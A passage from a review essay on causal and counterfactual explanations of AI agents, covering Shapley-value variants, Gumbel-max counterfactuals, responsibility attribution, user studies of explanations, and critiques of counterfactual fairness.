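They also compared the two conventions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity, and found that independent sampling came closer to each feature's true contribution. This was not a fully independent test, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what Shapley values with independent sampling give for a linear model.

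An attribution can be correct in this sense and still mislead someone who wants to know what predicts the outcome. Suppose the income on the form contains a known error and the policy subtracts it. The error is unrelated to whether people repay, but it gets a score because the policy uses it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that credit such variables, and treats this as a fault. But the credit is right for someone who asks what the agent would have done with a different input, because changing the recorded error could change the decision.

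Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, disagree with stopping at the model's inputs. They intervene on the features in the real world and let the effects spread to other features. The characteristic function is

v(C) = E[f(X) given do(X_C = x_C)],

where "do" means setting the features in C by hand. The difference becomes clear when the ignored feature is a cause of income. For the refused applicant, the ignored feature's score is as follows, with income as the only other feature each time.

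| Ignored feature | Conditional sampling | Independent sampling | Causal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, which income causes | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Group, which causes income | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Group, where neighbourhood causes both | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the causal version distinguishes the last two rows. It can also split a score into direct and indirect effects. Group's −0.1 in the second row is entirely indirect. Independent sampling measures only direct effects, so its column contains only zeros.

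Heskes and colleagues demonstrate their method with a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals, which is rather low for October and high for December. Independent sampling gave much the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. The causal version split the attribution between season and temperature and explained the two days differently.

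An alternative is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. For the refused applicant, group would then get −0.2 and income −0.3. This gives the whole indirect effect to the root cause, but the scores can jump when only the declared order changes. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. For an output of 1, each feature normally gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, even though the first has no effect on the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2.

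### What causal attributions require

Heskes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a complete causal model from practitioners. Their method instead asks for three things:

- a partial causal order, such as "season comes before weather";
- for features that share a place in the order, a judgement about whether they have a common cause or influence one another;
- enough data to estimate how the features vary together, for which they assume a multivariate normal distribution.

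This is much less than a full set of equations, but it brings back the argument about causes that attributions were supposed to avoid. Two auditors who disagree about whether group causes income will get different scores for the same decision. The method also takes more computation than independent sampling, and Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether the explanations meet practitioners' needs.

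Causal Shapley values are also complete, so the one-feature example applies to them. Because the feature has no others to affect, they give the same score of 1 to the function that rises and the one that falls. Knowing the causal graph helps to decide which features deserve credit, but it doesn't show how the policy's output changes between the baseline and the applicant.

A causal score also doesn't answer a counterfactual about one person. The refused applicant would have received the loan if they had been in group 1, yet group gets a score of only −0.1. The score is small because it averages over everyone in group 0, most of whom the agent refuses, and then over the two orders. The counterfactual concerns only this applicant, and computing it requires the equation for income as well as the causal graph.

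## Can we know what a different action would have led to?

The refused applicant's counterfactual was easy to compute because the toy model has an exact rule for income, in which a loan always adds 1. Real outcomes also depend on chance, so even a perfect experiment cannot always determine what another action would have led to in a particular case.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose an agent chooses between two antibiotics, A and B. A huge, perfectly run randomized trial found that each cures half of patients. The agent gives a patient A, and the patient stays ill. Would B have cured this patient?

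In one model, half of patients recover on either drug and nothing helps the rest, so B would have failed too. In the other, the infection has two equally common strains, and one drug kills only the first and the other only the second, so B would certainly have worked.

Y = 1 means a cure, and U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first model, Y = U under both drugs. In the second, Y = U under A and Y = 1 − U under B, so switching drugs would flip every patient's outcome. Both models predict the trial's results exactly, because each patient took only one drug.

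Many models in between fit the results as well.

| Type of patient | First model | Second model | Any compatible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers on either drug | 50% | 0% | s |
| Recovers only on A | 0% | 50% | 50% − s |
| Recovers only on B | 0% | 50% | 50% − s |
| Recovers on neither | 50% | 0% | s |

Among patients whom A fails to cure, B would have cured a share of 1 − 2s, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding patients to the trial would not narrow this range, but a laboratory test for the strain would, because it would measure part of the noise. Li and colleagues face the same uncertainty in their harm estimates and resolve it by assuming a correlation.

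### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed what has become the commonest way to choose one model. The possible outcomes compete, and the one with the highest score happens:

Y = argmax_j { log P(j | s, a) + g_j }.

P(j | s, a) is the probability of outcome j after action a in state s. Each g_j is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, and a program can produce each draw by computing −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. With Gumbel noise, the model selects each outcome j with probability exactly P(j | s, a), so it can reproduce any set of experimental results.

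To compute a counterfactual, a program samples values of g that would have produced the real outcome. It then replaces the probabilities with those for the other action and checks which outcome has the highest score. The two antibiotics have the same outcome probabilities, so the scores don't change and the outcome stays the same. Using Gumbel-max therefore means choosing the first model, in which B would have failed.

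This follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities under the real action and p′ those under the other one. After outcome i has happened, outcome j can replace it in the counterfactual only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i,

which means that the change of action must favour j more than i.

Suppose B cured 80% of patients instead of 50%. Under Gumbel-max, B would cure everyone whom A cures, and 60% of those whom A fails to cure. The trial results alone would be consistent with any value from 60% to 100% for that second figure. With only two outcomes, the choice of action in a Gumbel-max model changes the outcome for as few people as possible. An auditor using the model to look for patients harmed by the better drug would find none, because the model rules them out in advance.

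With more outcomes, stability doesn't determine the answer. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, outcome 2 happened, and the probabilities are:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the real action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Under the other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

One compatible model lines up the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each an interval as long as its probability, and picks a random point. If outcome 2 occurred, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, a point in that range would produce outcome 3, or outcome 4 if the order on the scale were 1, 2, 4, 3 instead.

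Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Stability excludes outcome 3 but allows any probability from 0 to 1 for outcome 4. Gumbel-max gives outcome 4 a probability of 23%, with a 77% chance that outcome 2 would have happened anyway, but these exact figures come from the choice of noise.

Oberst and Sontag state that their mechanism is "indistinguishable from any other causal mechanism based on data alone". They defend it by arguing that stability matches many people's intuitions about cause and effect. Those intuitions would be wrong for an infection with two strains. They propose a modest use for the model, which is to pick out cases for experts to review.

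### Searching for a better history

A doctor whose patient got worse may want to know which few decisions mattered most. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding the alternative sequence of actions with the best expected outcome that differs from the real one in at most k actions.

For each step t, they use Gumbel-max to compute P_t(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s would have led to s′, given what really happened at that step. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. It is the larger of two numbers:

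- keep the real action a_t: R(s, a_t) + Σ P_t(s′ | s, a_t) h(s′, r − 1, c);
- use up a change on the best other action a: R(s, a) + Σ P_t(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

When no changes are left, only the first option is available. The program works backwards from the last step. For n states, m actions and T steps, the computation grows in proportion to n²mTk. It produces a policy instead of a single list of actions, because the best second change may depend on how the first would have turned out.

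Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients with depression, who each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was symptom severity on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, one of 11. When the theme could be changed in up to three sessions, the expected improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth of them. Allowing more changes increased the expected improvement only slightly.

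For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The method most often changed sessions 10, 13 and 16, and the patient had begun to get worse again at session 10. It suggested replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, since restructuring thoughts is very hard for people with severe symptoms.

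Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were close to optimal in hindsight. Part of that result may come from their causal model, Gumbel-max. Under that model, switching between two themes that work about equally well on average would rarely have changed the outcome. But if each theme suits different patients, as each antibiotic suits a different strain, switching could have brought much larger gains, even with the same records. Tsirtsis and colleagues write that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the choice of causal model. The data is also limited, with at most 1,460 sessions for 55 combinations of severity and theme.

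### Assigning responsibility among agents

When several agents act together, people may want to know whose actions caused the result. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, answer this in three steps:

1. Find a minimal set of actions that, if changed together, would have changed the outcome.
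2. For each action in the set, check whether the agent would have had the same information in the changed history as in the real one.
3. Count the actions that pass this check as the actual cause. The others form a "contingency", a condition under which the cause makes a difference.

Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an example in which a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chooses and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Under their definition, only the assassin's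 action caused the death, because changing that action alone would have prevented it.

Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility divides the number of an agent's own actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If an agent took part in several causes, the highest score counts. This can give an agent a lower score for having a backup plan. An assassin who poisons the water at the first opportunity but would otherwise have done it at the second gets 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes. An assassin with no backup plan gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingencies out of the total, so both assassins get 1.

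An outcome can also have many causes. For one five-round card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, researchers found 19 minimal ways in which a team of two could have won.

These calculations assume that the analyst knows the noise, such as the other team's random choices. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) dropped that assumption. Its program samples noise that fits the observed game, computes everyone's responsibility score under each sample and averages the scores. In some cases the averages would stay far from the correct scores even with unlimited computation, because the observed game contained too little information about the noise.

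### Bounds over all compatible models

An analyst can report the range of answers that the compatible models give instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) starts from a general version of the four types of patient. Each type is a complete list of what would happen in every state under every action. Even with three states and two actions, there are 3⁶ = 729 types, and earlier methods had to search over the shares of all of them.

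Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds. Let q be the probability of what really happened, and r the probability of the outcome in question under the other action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

max{0, (r − (1 − q)) / q} and min{1, r / q}.

For the antibiotics, q and r are both 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1. If both were 0.9, the range would be 0.89 to 1. Bounds are therefore most useful when chance has little effect on the outcome.

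To narrow the range, Lally and colleagues assume stability and a second property, counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and not seeing a possible outcome can't make it more likely. Gumbel-max sometimes breaks the second half. In one of their small examples, it raises the probability of an outcome that could have happened but didn't from the usual 0.6 to 0.65. For the four outcomes above, the two assumptions put the probability of outcome 2 at 50–100% and that of outcome 4 at 0–50%.

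But the two assumptions also rule out the infection with two strains. Under these assumptions, the range for drug B shrinks to a single answer, that it would have failed. Users can drop the assumptions where they seem doubtful. Doing so widened the ranges only a little on average in the five test environments.

| Environment | Average width, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case return, policy from bounds | Worst-case return, Gumbel-max policy |
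|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, reliable moves | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, unreliable moves | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

The last two columns compare policies for improving on a real history, each under the compatible model that is worst for it. The policy from the bounds does better in every environment, as expected, because it maximises this number. Its caution also has drawbacks. When moves are unreliable, it repeats the real actions wherever it can't guarantee an improvement. For one sepsis history that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

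All this treats the transition probabilities as known, but in practice an analyst estimates them from records. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, put a confidence interval around each probability and carry it through to the bounds. In the grid world with reliable moves, they bounded what a better policy would have earned in each of 100 real histories. The averages were:

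| Simulated histories used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

An experiment could establish the policy's true average return, which is 333. The gap between 249 and 387 concerns what would have happened in individual histories, and it remains even when the probabilities are exact.

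The same paper looks for the fewest action changes that would have guaranteed a chosen expected reward under every model within the bounds. In one grid-world history, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept the agent out of the fire in most counterfactual histories, but it would never have reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in over 60% of counterfactual histories. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed, so an engineer who relied on it could wrongly believe that correcting one decision would have been enough.

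### Sensitivity analysis and recorded noise

Li and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis for their correlation. The same analysis works for the antibiotics, by varying s, the share of patients who would recover on either drug. If doctors are confident that s is at least 40%, they can conclude that B would have cured at most 20% of the patients whom A failed to cure. People with medical knowledge can argue about such a number more easily than about a choice of noise distribution. Oberst and Sontag suggested studying how much counterfactual histories depend on the chosen model. This is harder for an agent with many states, because no single number describes all the alternatives.

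A simulator avoids the problem if it records its random numbers. An analyst can then reuse them, change one action and compute what would have happened in that run. The program has to tie each random number to a particular event, such as "the second car's braking at step 12". If it just takes the next number on a list, one extra draw early in the run changes the numbers that all later events receive. The answer describes the simulated world, so it is only as accurate about the real world as the simulator is.

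The same approach works for the random draws that pick a language model's words. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer Gumbel noise that would have produced an existing text. They then alter the network and generate the text again with the same noise. Every difference between the two texts comes from the alteration, whereas in an ordinary rerun some could come from chance. They found that edits meant to change how a model treats gender also changed unrelated text.

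Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel model mainly by precedent in research on human choice. A developer who has recorded the random numbers doesn't need to infer the noise, but the replay's result still depends on how the program picks words. If the program lines words up on a scale from 0 to 1, like the four outcomes above, the same random number can select a different word, even one that the alteration made less likely. The result would be accurate for that program, but it would reflect the order of the vocabulary list. Developers who want informative replays should therefore consider this when choosing a sampling method.

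### Hidden causes in logged data

Even a perfect experiment can leave us uncertain about what a different action would have led to in an individual case. With records of past decisions, the estimated average effects of the actions can be wrong too, if the people who made the decisions knew something that affected the outcomes but isn't in the records.

Oberst and Sontag used a simulation of sepsis treatment to show how bad this can get. Four vital signs determine whether a patient dies or goes home, and a fifth of patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose levels less stable. They used a near-optimal policy with access to all this information to treat 1,000 simulated patients, deviating from it at random 5% of the time. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records and trained a new policy on the remaining data.

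Three methods of evaluating the new policy from the records, including one based on Gumbel-max, rated it above the original, but it was much worse. The records suggested that patients usually go home if treatment stops once the three vital signs other than glucose are normal, but the original policy also had access to glucose when it decided to stop.

About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the Gumbel-max counterfactuals, would have gone home under the new policy. One of them had dangerously low glucose at several points where the new policy would have stopped treatment, yet the patient went home in all five simulated alternatives. A doctor with the full chart would notice the mistake, so the counterfactuals were useful for finding the fault even though they were wrong.

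Lally and colleagues' bounds would not have revealed the error, because they rely on the records including all common causes. They would have given a range around the wrong probabilities. The older search over all types can allow for hidden causes, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Hidden causes can also be dealt with in ways that don't work for the two antibiotics. Recording glucose or assigning treatments at random would correct the estimated average effects, but the antibiotic trial already assigns treatments at random and its problem remains. The therapy study may have both problems, since a therapist chooses a theme after talking to the patient and knows much more about them than a severity score records.

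### Which claims need a counterfactual

Some claims about agents need only the results of interventions, which good experiments can provide. Claims about what would have happened to the same person or in the same run need a full counterfactual.

| | Interventions are enough | A full counterfactual is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How does the decision change with the income on the form? Does removing a threat make blackmail rarer? | Would this patient have recovered on the other drug? Which agent caused this failure? |
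| Fairness | What would the overall loan rate be if everyone had the incomes and label of group 1? | Would this applicant have received the loan as a member of group 1? |
| Harm | Does a treatment raise the death rate? Does a policy keep expected defaults below a cap? | Did a treatment kill someone who would otherwise have lived? How many people did it harm in this way? |

Some claims about a whole population, such as the number of people harmed, still belong in the last column. Other claims look counterfactual but are easy to check. A deterministic policy has no noise to infer, so feeding it a different income shows exactly what it would have done.

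The fairness methods tested on the PowerED data produce a single counterfactual for each person by assuming additive noise or matching ranks. If the assumption is false, that counterfactual can be wrong even though the scores within each group look the same.

Which column matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to cure as many future patients as possible needs only the trial, which shows that the two antibiotics work equally well. A malpractice court has to decide whether this patient's injury would have occurred without the doctor's mistake. If the mistake was choosing A over B, the court can't tell from the trial and would need evidence such as a stored sample that still shows the strain.

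## Do people understand agents better with causal explanations?

Whether an explanation helps its readers is a question for experiments with people. These experiments measure several different things, and a good result on one is easy to mistake for a good result on another. For someone who oversees the lending agent, the main ones are:

- Satisfaction: does this person find the explanation clear and complete?
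- Prediction: can they work out what the agent will do with the next applicant?
- Trust: do they feel confident relying on the agent?
- Decision quality: do they make better decisions with the explanation, for example by overturning the agent's bad refusals and leaving the sound ones alone?

Predictions and decisions can be right or wrong, while satisfaction and trust are ratings. A higher rating isn't always better, since trusting a bad agent is a mistake.

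### The StarCraft II studies

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models on 120 people, in four groups of 30. One group only watched clips of the StarCraft II agent. Another also received explanations that named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, short for one group and more detailed for the other. After five clips, everyone watched eight new ones and predicted the agent's next action each time. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0.

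| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Short causal explanations | 10.90 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the first two groups did little better. Short causal explanations led to significantly higher scores than clips alone (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034), but detailed causal explanations did not. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the group with short causal explanations predicted about 68% of the actions correctly, compared with 53% for the clips-only group.

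Participants also rated the short causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, by 0.7 to 1 point on a five-point scale. Ratings of whether the explanations helped them understand differed by only 0.4 points, which was not significant. The people who predicted best were therefore not clearly more likely to feel that they understood the agent.

None of the four trust ratings differed significantly, but Madumal and colleagues claim in their abstract that causal explanations did better on all three measures, including trust. In the body of the paper, they suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If so, a good explanation shouldn't have raised trust in it.

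As with the automatic tests of these models, good predictions don't prove that people learned how this agent chooses. They may have learned how the game works and assumed that the agent plays sensibly. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because every participant watched the same agent.

The follow-up study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, first asked 30 people to write their own explanations of what the agent did. These explanations mostly referred to a later action that depended on the present one, which led the researchers to add distal actions. In the main experiment, 90 people each went through three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with a causal explanation and one with a distal explanation, and answered four questions per scenario.

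| Scenario | Correct, no explanation | Correct, causal | Correct, distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The fighting scenario is close to the game in the first study, and causal explanations again improved predictions by 15 percentage points, but the evidence is weaker. The difference is significant if all 120 answers per condition are treated as independent (p = 0.019), but four answers from one person are not independent. A test that compares people gives p = 0.056. In the other two scenarios, causal explanations were not significantly better than no explanation on either test.

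Distal explanations were better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but better than causal ones only in the building task. That task also comes closest to measuring decisions, because participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent. Part of the large improvement, from 50% to 81%, may have occurred because a distal explanation names a later action, which let people read the next step more or less directly from it. This would still be useful to someone working with an agent, but it wouldn't require a deeper understanding of how the agent decides.

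### Experts with causal graphs or SHAP values

Few studies directly compare causal explanations with feature attributions for agents. The CausalXRL study by Zhang and colleagues did so with eight experts in real-time strategy games, who had each played for over seven years. The experts predicted what would happen a few steps ahead in MicroRTS, using either a causal graph for the current position or SHAP values and the option to look back at earlier positions. Each expert worked under both conditions and answered different questions in each.

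The experts gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal graphs and four out of eight with SHAP. These totals suggest that each expert answered one question per condition. Four experts would then have done better with the graph and none with SHAP. Even if the two conditions were equally good, all four would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues write that they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons.

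The conditions also differed in more than the type of explanation, because only people in the SHAP condition could look back. The appendix mentions only game positions for that condition, so it is somewhat unclear how large a part SHAP played. At least one question also suited the graphs. It asked which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the arrows in the graph represent just such effects of one unit count on another. A question about which feature the policy responded to might have favoured SHAP.

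One expert said that the directed links made them "feel more confident in predicting the agent's next moves" than SHAP did. Average trust ratings for the graphs of single positions ranged from 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues report no trust ratings for SHAP to compare these with, and participants may have rated the tool generously because its developers were asking.

A small exploratory study like this is useful for finding where people get stuck. A pair of negative arrows between two types of unit puzzled one expert, who understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained. Several others valued the overall graph because working out such strategies would normally take a lot of watching. The study can also justify a larger trial, but it can't establish how much causal graphs help, or whether they help more than attributions.

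### Ratings of driving explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations of an automated car's behaviour with explanations written by people. 54 participants watched animated driving scenes and explained the car's actions in their own words. Then 200 others rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones, without being asked to predict what the car would do.

Raters scored CEMA's explanations at least as highly as human ones. For half of the ratings, the researchers marked which explanations came from CEMA, and the two kinds scored about the same. Without the marking, the human explanations scored 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale, a small but significant difference. This is a respectable result for automatically generated sentences, but the people who wrote the human explanations were guessing at the car's reasons from a video, so an explanation could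 match theirs in quality and still be wrong about why the car acted as it did.

Half of the participants rated their trust in automated vehicles before reading the explanations, and the other half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. Gyevnar and colleagues count this as a positive effect of CEMA, but people wrote most of the explanations those participants had read, so the comparison doesn't show that CEMA caused the difference. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but this may only mean that people who like automated vehicles also like explanations of what the vehicles do.

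### Explanations without a causal model

Explanations can improve predictions without being causal. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes teams of agents, such as rescue robots, that each act on what they can see nearby. The method records which tasks the agents complete and in what order, then turns the pattern into sentences such as "task B may need to be completed".

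This explanation comes only from the observed order of events, though it sounds causal. If the robots always put out a fire before rescuing a victim, the method can list putting out the fire as a condition for the rescue, even if they could have rescued the victim first. To find out whether they could, someone would have to remove the fire or make the robots skip it.

In one experiment, 20 people answered questions about summaries of a team's behaviour. They got 4.25 of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with a baseline that showed a separate diagram for each agent. In another, 21 people answered questions about when a team does a task, why it doesn't, and what it does next. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three, by more than two standard deviations. The baseline in this experiment left out anything uncertain and merged the separate explanations for each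 agent, so the study mainly shows that people benefit from knowing how the agents' tasks fit together.

In the first experiment, better understanding did not consistently lead to higher ratings. Participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly with each kind of summary before they rated it, yet they rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred the baseline's familiar flowchart layout. In the second experiment, all seven ratings rose along with the scores.

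### Counterfactual explanations of simpler systems

Outside work on agents, *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports a controlled experiment in which 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who read counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those who read descriptions without an explanation, but no more accurately than those who read causal explanations. Yet the counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted them more. A developer who chose between the two types by asking users which they preferred would pick counterfactual explanations, but users would not predict the system's decisions any more accurately.

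Other results are mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews several experiments, mostly on systems that make decisions from tables of data. In an early experiment by Lim and colleagues, "why not" explanations did no better than other types. Another experiment found that counterfactual explanations influenced people's responses to biased and unbiased classifiers more than three alternatives did, but it used few test cases. Van der Waa and colleagues ran a carefully controlled study with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. They found less evidence that counterfactual explanations work, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

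A counterfactual explanation of an agent's decision can show either a different situation or a different action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) takes the second approach, showing users what the agent's chosen action led to beside what a rejected action would have led to. Users have to infer the agent's preferences by comparing the two outcomes, unless the display also breaks down the expected reward for each action.

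Many newer methods have not been tested with users. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compare four ways to generate counterfactual situations for an agent that moves bikes between hire stations. The fastest took under a millisecond per explanation, but 18% of its situations were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The other three produced only possible situations but took between 35 seconds and more than three minutes. Automatic measures can't show whether people would notice the impossible situations or accept the wait. Gajcin and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation.

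### Persuasive but false explanations

"To avoid a likely loss" is a satisfying but false explanation for a refusal by the faulty lending agent, which uses a whole-number rule. People who believe it will wrongly expect the agent to grant a loan at an income of 5.5, and will have no reason to look for the fault.

An ordinary prediction test can fail to show that someone believes a false explanation of an agent. Suppose the test has 20 applicants, and the faulty agent and the sound one make the same decision about 16 of them. Someone who believes the false explanation predicts those 16 correctly and scores 80%, which may well be higher than the score of people given no explanation. But they get the other four wrong, and only those four distinguish the two agents.

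Researchers could detect the problem by deliberately including false explanations. All participants would oversee the faulty agent, and the researchers would randomly assign them to read a true explanation of its decisions, the explanation written for the sound agent, or no explanation. They would then test participants on applicants for whom the two agents decide differently. If participants rated the false explanation as highly as the true one but made worse predictions after reading it, their satisfaction would not protect them from being misled. The same test works for feature attributions, which can also be convincing and wrong.

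The CausalXRL study shows how easily this could happen. The expert who was puzzled by the two negative arrows came to accept them as a clear and valid trade-off. Those arrows disappeared from the overall graph under a stricter statistical threshold, so the expert's first doubts may have been right.

Tests of decision quality need similar care. Suppose an app gives correct yes-or-no advice 80% of the time, and people follow 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They decide correctly in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. If a persuasive explanation makes them follow 90% of all advice, that rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, even though they are no better at recognising bad advice and now follow 90% of it instead of 70%. Researchers can see this only if they report results for right and wrong advice separately, as the insulin result illustrates.

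Such experiments need agents with known faults, which researchers can build. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes a Space Invaders agent that can't see its own laser cannon. The counterfactual images for this agent change the screen so that it would do the opposite, but they leave the cannon in the same place. A careful viewer could discover the fault from that, and an experiment could count how many people do.

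## Does counterfactual fairness help those it protects?

The tests on PowerED and the lending agent measured fairness by how many decisions would change if the person's group were different. This doesn't show whether the people affected end up better off. Critics argue that they often don't, that the counterfactual may make no sense for an attribute like race, and that counterfactual fairness amounts to requiring equal rates across groups.

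### Policies that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make the welfare objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They imagine a college with a fixed number of places. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their academic preparation and their admissions test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Graduation depends on preparation and on being admitted.

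The people judging the college's policy all value graduates, and they value admitting students from a disadvantaged target group to different degrees. Each scores an admission as

u = (chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the target group),

where λ is zero or more and varies from person to person. A policy is Pareto dominated if some other affordable policy is at least as good in everyone's eyes and better in someone's. It is strongly Pareto dominated if everyone strictly prefers the other policy.

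Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and computed the best policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. Each of these policies was strongly dominated, meaning that another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

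To see where the lottery comes from, suppose a college's applicants can have only two scores, high or low, and that any of them might have had either score if they had grown up in the other group.

1. Find the type of applicant with the highest chance of admission, p. Say it is high scorers outside the target group.
2. Their twins in the target group are a mixture of high and low scorers. Fairness requires the twins' average chance to be p. Nobody's chance exceeds p, so every twin's chance must be exactly p.
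3. The twins of target-group applicants are likewise a mixture of high and low scorers outside the group. By the same argument, they all have a chance of p.

Suppose this college has 100 places, and 100 people from each group apply. In the target group, 40 applicants have high scores, compared with 60 in the other group. High scorers graduate 90% of the time and low scorers 50%.

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Expected graduates |
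|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 70 |
| Admit 40 high and 15 low scorers from the target group, and 45 high scorers from the other | 55 | 84 |

Anyone with a λ of zero or more prefers the second policy. Adding information might not help much. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, a fair policy could select applicants by age but still not by test score.

### How general the result is

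The general theorem covers any set of decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. For almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactuals, every counterfactually fair policy is strongly dominated, meaning that there is another feasible policy that all of these decision-makers strictly prefer.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If there are m possible combinations of characteristics, a distribution is a list of m probabilities that add up to 1, and all such lists together form a geometric shape. The exceptions have zero volume in this shape, so a list picked at random from any smooth distribution over the shape has zero probability of being an exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues use an extension of this idea to infinitely many combinations.

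The theorem also has conditions, mainly that the scores u a person would get in each group have a joint density, which roughly means that knowing one score doesn't fix the other. The lending agent's world breaks this condition because the twin's income is always exactly 2 higher. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if race always shifted test scores by a constant, separate thresholds that far apart would be fair without a lottery. The lending thresholds of 4 and 6 are likewise 2 apart, matching the shift in income. If repayment becomes likelier as income rises and the lender can make loans to half of all applicants, someone who values lending to group 0 enough would choose these thresholds, so they are not dominated.

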